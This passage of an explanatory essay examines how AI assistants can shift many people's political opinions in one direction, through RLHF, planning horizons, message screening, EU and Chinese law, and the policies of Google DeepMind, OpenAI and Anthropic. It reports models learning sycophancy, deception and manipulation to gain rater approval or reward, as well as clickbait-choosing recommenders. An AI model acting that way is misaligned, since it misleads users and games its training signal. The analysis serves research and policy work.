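A limit on training also doesn't stop customers from instructing a model to persuade. Developers could make their models refuse, but then they would be deciding which positions people can get help arguing for. If an assistant wrote campaign material for supporters of the congestion charge but refused to write it for opponents, its refusals would favor the supporters.

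### User approval as a reward

Developers also train chatbots on people's approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Carroll and colleagues note that raters judge an answer after they have read it, when it may already have influenced them. They compare training on these ratings to final reward, which scores everything by a person's last state of mind. Unless developers take precautions, a chatbot may learn to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could explain sycophantic and deceptive behavior that other researchers have observed in language models.

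Training can also turn a weak preference among raters into a strong slant. Suppose a chatbot gives a balanced answer about the empty lot half the time and an answer that favors the garage the other half, and 55% of raters prefer the second. In the usual mathematical model of this training, the difference between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by

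e^(0.2/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behavior. If β is 0.05, the chatbot ends up favoring the garage about 98% of the time. Almost every resident would then hear an answer that only slightly more than half of the raters liked, and nobody would have intended to promote garages.

Approval is also a poor check on accuracy. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Training a chatbot on their ratings would therefore not reward it for being accurate.

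Developers can't easily stop training on raters' approval, because it shows them which answers people find clear and useful. They could have raters check an answer's claims before choosing, but checking is slow and expensive, and it helps only with facts. They could also leave contested political and moral questions out of this part of the training, but that would let the chatbot keep whatever slant it had picked up from its original training text.

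### Shortening the horizon

A third possible limit is on a system's horizon, the number of steps ahead it is trained to optimize for. Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by showing that it depends on the kind of influence.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time. If it takes 20 conversations to wear down someone's loyalty to a political party, a system with a 10-conversation horizon can't learn during training that doing so would increase its reward. The same restriction could stop an AI tutor from learning to teach a difficult idea over several weeks.

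A short horizon also removes the incentive for influence that costs too much at first. That is why Bob's AI system gained by turning him into a conspiracy theorist only over three steps or more. In general, let r₀ be the average score per step that a system can earn without changing someone, r₁ the average once it has changed her, and C the one-time cost of the change. Over a horizon of H steps, changing her pays if

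H(r₁ − r₀) > C

For Bob, r₁ − r₀ is 100 − 10 = 90. The first step scores −100 instead of 100, a loss of 200. H must therefore be more than 200/90, or about 2.2.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing her, then every optimal policy under real-time reward will change her once the horizon is long enough. This is true even when the gain is very small. With the same initial loss of 200, a gain of just 0.1 per step makes up for the loss after 2,000 steps. Someone who used an assistant ten times a day would reach 2,000 steps in less than seven months.

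However, even a horizon of one step leaves some incentives in place. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline attracts more clicks now but makes the user lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose clickbait earns 12 points from a trusting user and an honest recommendation earns 10, but clickbait earns only 6 once the user has lost trust. A system that considers one step at a time always chooses clickbait and earns 12 + 9 × 6 = 66 points over ten recommendations, whereas honest recommendations would have earned 100. A system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait because the loss of trust would lower its score. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

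Persuasion can also work within one step. In the *Science* experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Full conversations added only 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so one message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A short horizon is therefore a better defense against slow manipulation than against a well-written, one-sided argument.

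### Screening messages for manipulation

Some AI safety researchers have proposed protecting people who receive persuasive messages by having each person's own AI system read incoming messages first. The system could block a message, add a warning or explain a likely error. It would treat a message as suspect if it pulled the person away from the conclusion she would reach through idealized deliberation, meaning the thinking she would do under good conditions with nobody trying to steer her.

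For example, let X be the rating of the congestion charge that a resident would reach through idealized deliberation. Her AI system can't observe X, so it uses the rating she actually gives, X′, to form a best guess, X″. A lobbyist then sends her a message designed to raise X′. If the system has all the lobbyist's information, it can predict the message's effect as well as he can. When a message usually adds five points, the system subtracts five, so the lobbyist can't push X″ in any direction he can predict. This would protect decisions the system makes for her, but not a ballot on which she entered X′ herself, unless the system also stopped the message or persuaded her to discount it.

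The proposal assumes that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose the lobbyist's AI system drafts 12 messages that a sincere neighbor might have written and sends the one that helps his cause most. If the drafts' effects average zero and have a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 12 adds about 1.6 points to her rating on average. Her system could easily attribute the effect of one such message to chance. But ten of them would add about 16 points, while ten sincere messages would typically raise or lower her rating by only about 3. If her system can estimate each message's effect, it would soon detect the pattern.

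Ordinary argument makes this much harder. Her system receives only the messages the lobbyist sent, not the drafts he rejected. If the charge is a good idea, honest neighbors' arguments may also favor it by 1.6 points each, and the two series would look the same. Her system could check whether a factual claim is true, but to judge an argument about what residents owe one another, it would have to determine which moral reasoning is sound. Philosophers have no agreed method for doing that.

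Her system could instead learn what each sender would normally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If a neighbor's views changed, his own assistant might tell him that other people's systems would treat him as manipulated if he expressed his new views. Moral progress would depend on which opinions the filters classed as normal. If the filters were bad from the start, people might also struggle to cooperate on better ones, because any suggested improvement could be part of an attack.

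One reply is that people could put off difficult moral questions until they have better tools, and their AI systems could meanwhile refuse to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This is more plausible for questions about the far future than for questions a town has to vote on this year. It also requires people to stop arguing about morality online, or at least to let their AI systems protect them from the effects.

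For aggregation, there is a further difficulty. If most people used one company's filter, its mistakes would affect them all in the same direction.

### What limits on persuasion would cost

Persuasion can also reduce an error that everyone shares. Suppose every resident has read the faulty traffic survey and underestimates the garage's traffic by about 100 cars a day. Averaging their estimates can't correct this, but an assistant that convinced each resident to raise their estimate by 50 cars would halve the error. If a general limit made the assistant half as persuasive, residents would raise their estimates by only 25 cars, and three quarters of the error would remain.

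Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect that persisted at a follow-up two months later. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and colleagues in which language models convinced people to adopt such beliefs. Limiting persuasive ability alone would therefore make AI worse at correcting false beliefs as well as at spreading them.

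It would also be hard to limit persuasion without limiting information. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. A developer who cut the number of claims would make the system less persuasive, but people would also learn less from it.

Accuracy may be a better target than persuasiveness. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were, so developers may be able to require accuracy without making an assistant less useful as a source of arguments. Users would then change their views for better reasons, though not necessarily by less. An accuracy requirement would rule out made-up crime statistics, but it would not stop an assistant from describing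 the flooding truthfully and never mentioning the cheap drain.

The value of limiting AI persuasion also depends on what people would encounter instead, and much human campaigning is selective or misleading. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Replacing a misleading leaflet with a more accurate chatbot could be an improvement, even if the chatbot persuaded more people. But a single popular chatbot may replace the different slants of many rival leaflets with one shared slant.

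Limits on the largest companies would leave small open models available to anyone. Models the size of Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop. The 2025 preprint of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *Science* paper reports that a reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Retraining a model to be more persuasive still took more than a laptop. The researchers used OpenAI's service to train a version of GPT-4o as the reward model, using tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion. OpenAI could refuse such requests, though someone could build a reward model from an open model instead. The data may be harder to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the 2026 study, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because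 people could use them to train persuasive systems.

A campaign with its own model also has to find people willing to talk to it, whereas a major assistant already has hundreds of millions of users. Limits on major assistants therefore cover the systems most able to shift many people's judgments in the same direction, even if they do little to stop a determined propagandist.

### Shifts that nobody trained for

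The chatbots in the everyday policy conversations shifted many people's views in the same direction, even without instructions to persuade. They may have picked up a slant from their training text, or mentioned some facts more often than others.

Routine updates can also make an assistant more persuasive. The newer of the two GPT-4o versions was over a third more persuasive than the older one when the researchers told it to persuade. Developers don't publish the details of this kind of training, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible or whether OpenAI expected it.

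A persuasive assistant shifts users' average opinion only if it favors one side. Suppose an assistant moves each user by 10 points toward whichever side it takes, and argues for the congestion charge in 60% of conversations and against it in 40%. The average user moves by 6 − 4 = 2 points toward the charge. Making the assistant 30% less persuasive would reduce this average shift to 1.4 points. Having it argue each side equally often would eliminate the average shift, however persuasive it was.

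Equal treatment suits disputes about values better than questions of fact. A developer would also have to find the slant before correcting it. If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift would need about 3,500 people who discussed the charge with the assistant and as many in a control group. A developer could run such experiments for a few important questions, but people ask assistants about far more questions than any developer could test this way.

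## Enforcing limits on persuasion through law and company policy

A developer that finds a slant in its assistant may not want to correct it, so limits on persuasion work better if outsiders can enforce them. Lawmakers and companies have mostly written their rules for cases where somebody manipulates somebody else, but correlated value corruption may have no manipulator and no identifiable victim.

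Suppose 10 million people use the same chatbot before a national referendum on congestion charges. Because of an unintended slant in the chatbot, 51% of them vote for the charge instead of 50%. That adds 100,000 votes for the charge, enough to decide a close referendum. If the chatbot moved nobody the other way, it changed the votes of only about one in 51 of the users who voted for the charge, and none of them can show that hers was one of the votes it changed.

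### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II* of the EU AI Act, bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, says in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only if an AI system uses a banned technique, the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow.

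The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Despite the word "purposefully", the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as requiring only that the system use such techniques, whatever any human intended. On this reading, a chatbot that had learned from its raters to flatter people could break the law, although the guidelines are not binding. A recital to the EU AI Act describes manipulative techniques as ones that impair people's free choice in ways they don't notice or can't resist. Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant in the experiments described earlier didn't notice the slant, so a regulator could probably show that users were unaware. It would be much harder to show that mentioning some true facts more often than others is a manipulative technique.

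The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's final text covers material distortion even when it is unintended, and harm to groups as well as to individuals. But a regulator must show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A randomized experiment could show that a chatbot changed votes, though not whose, but it could not show that anyone's judgment was impaired, since accurate information can change votes too.

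The recital mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as significant harms. Other harms may count, but a slightly different referendum result doesn't obviously qualify. A driver who has to pay the charge has lost money, but the loss results from a national vote, and the driver may never have used the chatbot. A regulator could argue that millions of tiny effects add up to one significant harm to a group, but Article 5 contains no rule for adding them up.

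The company therefore couldn't avoid liability under Article 5 just by proving that it meant no harm. Its better defenses would be that the chatbot used no manipulative technique and that nobody suffered significant harm.

### The EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies to deal with such risks before anyone is harmed. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on the EU AI Act website.

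Companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

The code treats harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, including by targeting large populations. The referendum chatbot affects a large population but has no strategy behind it. A company might still have to consider it, because the code also expects companies to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator looking for a breach would examine whether the company had assessed the risk properly. The code sets no maximum opinion shift, so a company could measure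 a one-point shift, call it acceptable and release the model.

### China's rules on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published rules for AI companions on April 10, 2026, effective July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The agencies were worried about risks including emotional dependency and psychological harm. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce irrational decisions or infringe users' rights, according to *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua in the Macau Post Daily.

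The rules apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security notes that the rules exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. An assistant that calmly gives a slanted answer about a congestion charge is therefore probably exempt. A companion app that gave the same answer would be covered, but officials would still need to show that it had played on the user's emotions.

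### Google DeepMind's threshold

Several developers have policies on manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, contains the current wording. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in particular high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. Before widely releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards in place and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

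The referendum chatbot would probably not reach this threshold. It changes few people's votes, and the framework classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model. Version 3.1 adds a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe for biological and some other risks, but not for manipulation.

Google DeepMind may also conclude that releasing its model adds little risk if other companies have already released similar models with weak safeguards. This reasoning makes sense when the risk is a propagandist, who could switch to another model, but not when it is an unintended slant, because each assistant shifts the views of its own users and those shifts add up.

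Google DeepMind has tested its models' ability to manipulate people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers measured whether a model changed minds and how often it tried manipulative tactics. In simulated investment decisions and choices between dietary supplements, they compared models told to manipulate, models steered less explicitly, and a condition without AI. The models used the most manipulative tactics when told to do so and were least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a good result on investments would be weak evidence about referendums. Google DeepMind has published the materials, which other researchers could use to test a chatbot that has no instructions to persuade.

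The company still decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its process for handling severe risks. The highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category on April 15, 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

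The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow shift in opinion would not easily meet the last criterion, especially since the persuasive effects in the experiments described earlier mostly faded within months, although an election result is harder to undo.

The blogger thezvi criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion was no longer even a category for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, but because of the risk of cyberattacks rather than persuasion.

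OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the EU code and a California law, does cover manipulation, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It sets none for manipulation, because it considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch propagandists, whose accounts may show suspicious activity. But the users of the referendum chatbot would all be asking ordinary questions, so monitoring for misuse would find nothing.

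OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for its models' behavior, commits the company not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The company revised the document on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among its core values. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the basic commitments are unchanged and quotes a new example in which a user who once said she was a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good answer gives the views of supporters and critics, while a bad one silently adopts a Democratic slant. This rule applies even if nobody intended the slant, but a reader could miss a small one in any single answer.

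Outsiders can partly check whether models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against written rules for their behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, complied 79% of the time on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. The test judged the models' answers but did not measure whether they changed anyone's opinion.

### Anthropic's rules and tests

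In September 2025, Anthropic relaxed its rules on political uses of its model, Claude, replacing a general ban on campaigning and lobbying with a ban on voter targeting and on deceptive or disruptive political uses. The rules prohibit customers from using Claude to impersonate an election official, but they don't cover unintended slant in its ordinary answers.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers the referendum chatbot more directly. Under it, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward those views could have an outsized effect on society. This applies even when there is no malicious customer, false claim or victim. But the constitution is a guide for training, and users who think Claude has departed from it have no obvious way to enforce it.

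In November 2025, Anthropic published a test for political slant that measures whether models respond equally well to paired requests from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs. This kind of test can catch a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. But a balanced answer can still move opinion if one side's arguments are new to most readers, so a company also has to study how answers affect the people who read them.

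### Auditing whole populations

A population-level audit would measure how much an assistant shifts its users' views on average, without having to identify a culprit or a victim. For the referendum chatbot, auditors could randomly assign people to use the chatbot or receive no assistance, then ask how they would vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 51%, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. They would have to repeat the test for every question and after every major update.

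The company's records could make the audit much cheaper. Suppose only a tenth of users asked the chatbot about the charge. If it influenced nobody else, a one-point rise in overall support would require a ten-point rise among those who asked. The company could identify people as they asked, randomly give half of them a balanced briefing instead of the chatbot's usual answer, and invite both groups to take a short survey. About 400 responses from each group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

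Auditors would need the company to carry out the random assignment and tell them how many people ask about each topic. They would also need samples of the answers and a list of model updates to trace a shift to its cause. They wouldn't need anyone's name or full chat history. To save money, they could first check many answers for slant and run experiments only on the topics with the most slanted answers, though this would miss answers that looked balanced but still persuaded people.

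Auditors who ran such experiments during a campaign would change what some voters read. They could reduce that problem by recruiting volunteers or testing well before the vote.

Companies are unlikely to do all of this voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for regulation. It requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate, and to give approved researchers access to data.

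### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Suppose an audit confirms the one-point shift, but the shift came from accurate pollution figures that voters hadn't seen. A regulator that ordered the company to remove the shift would be forcing it to keep relevant facts from voters.

The main free-speech objection to penalizing companies when their chatbots change people's opinions is that the penalty would punish good arguments along with bad ones. Companies could avoid it by having their chatbots refuse to discuss politics, which would deprive readers of a useful source of information. The penalty would also face constitutional problems in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and companies could argue that the same applies to a chatbot's answers.

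The objection about state power is even stronger. Governments have a stake in most referendums and in every election. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the state there already decides which political influence is acceptable. Even an honest regulator that got neutrality slightly wrong could enlarge the common shift it was trying to prevent. If an assistant used by half the country has a two-point slant, it shifts the country's average by one point, and rival assistants may offset some of that. If every assistant had to follow an official standard with the same slant, the average would shift by two points and no rival would be allowed to offset it.

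Leaving the decision to companies doesn't avoid the problem, because someone at OpenAI had to decide what a balanced account of the Supreme Court's ruling looks like. Users can leave a company more easily than a country, but they can't leave because of a slant they don't know about.

Lawmakers could therefore require companies to allow audits and publish the results, without giving any official the power to change the answers. People from opposing sides could choose the questions together and keep them secret until the audit ended, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Fines could be limited to conduct that is wrong whichever side it helps, such as inventing statistics or hiding that someone paid for a slant. The referendum chatbot's company would not be fined if its facts were right, but both campaigns could read the answers that had persuaded people and reply to them before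 the vote.
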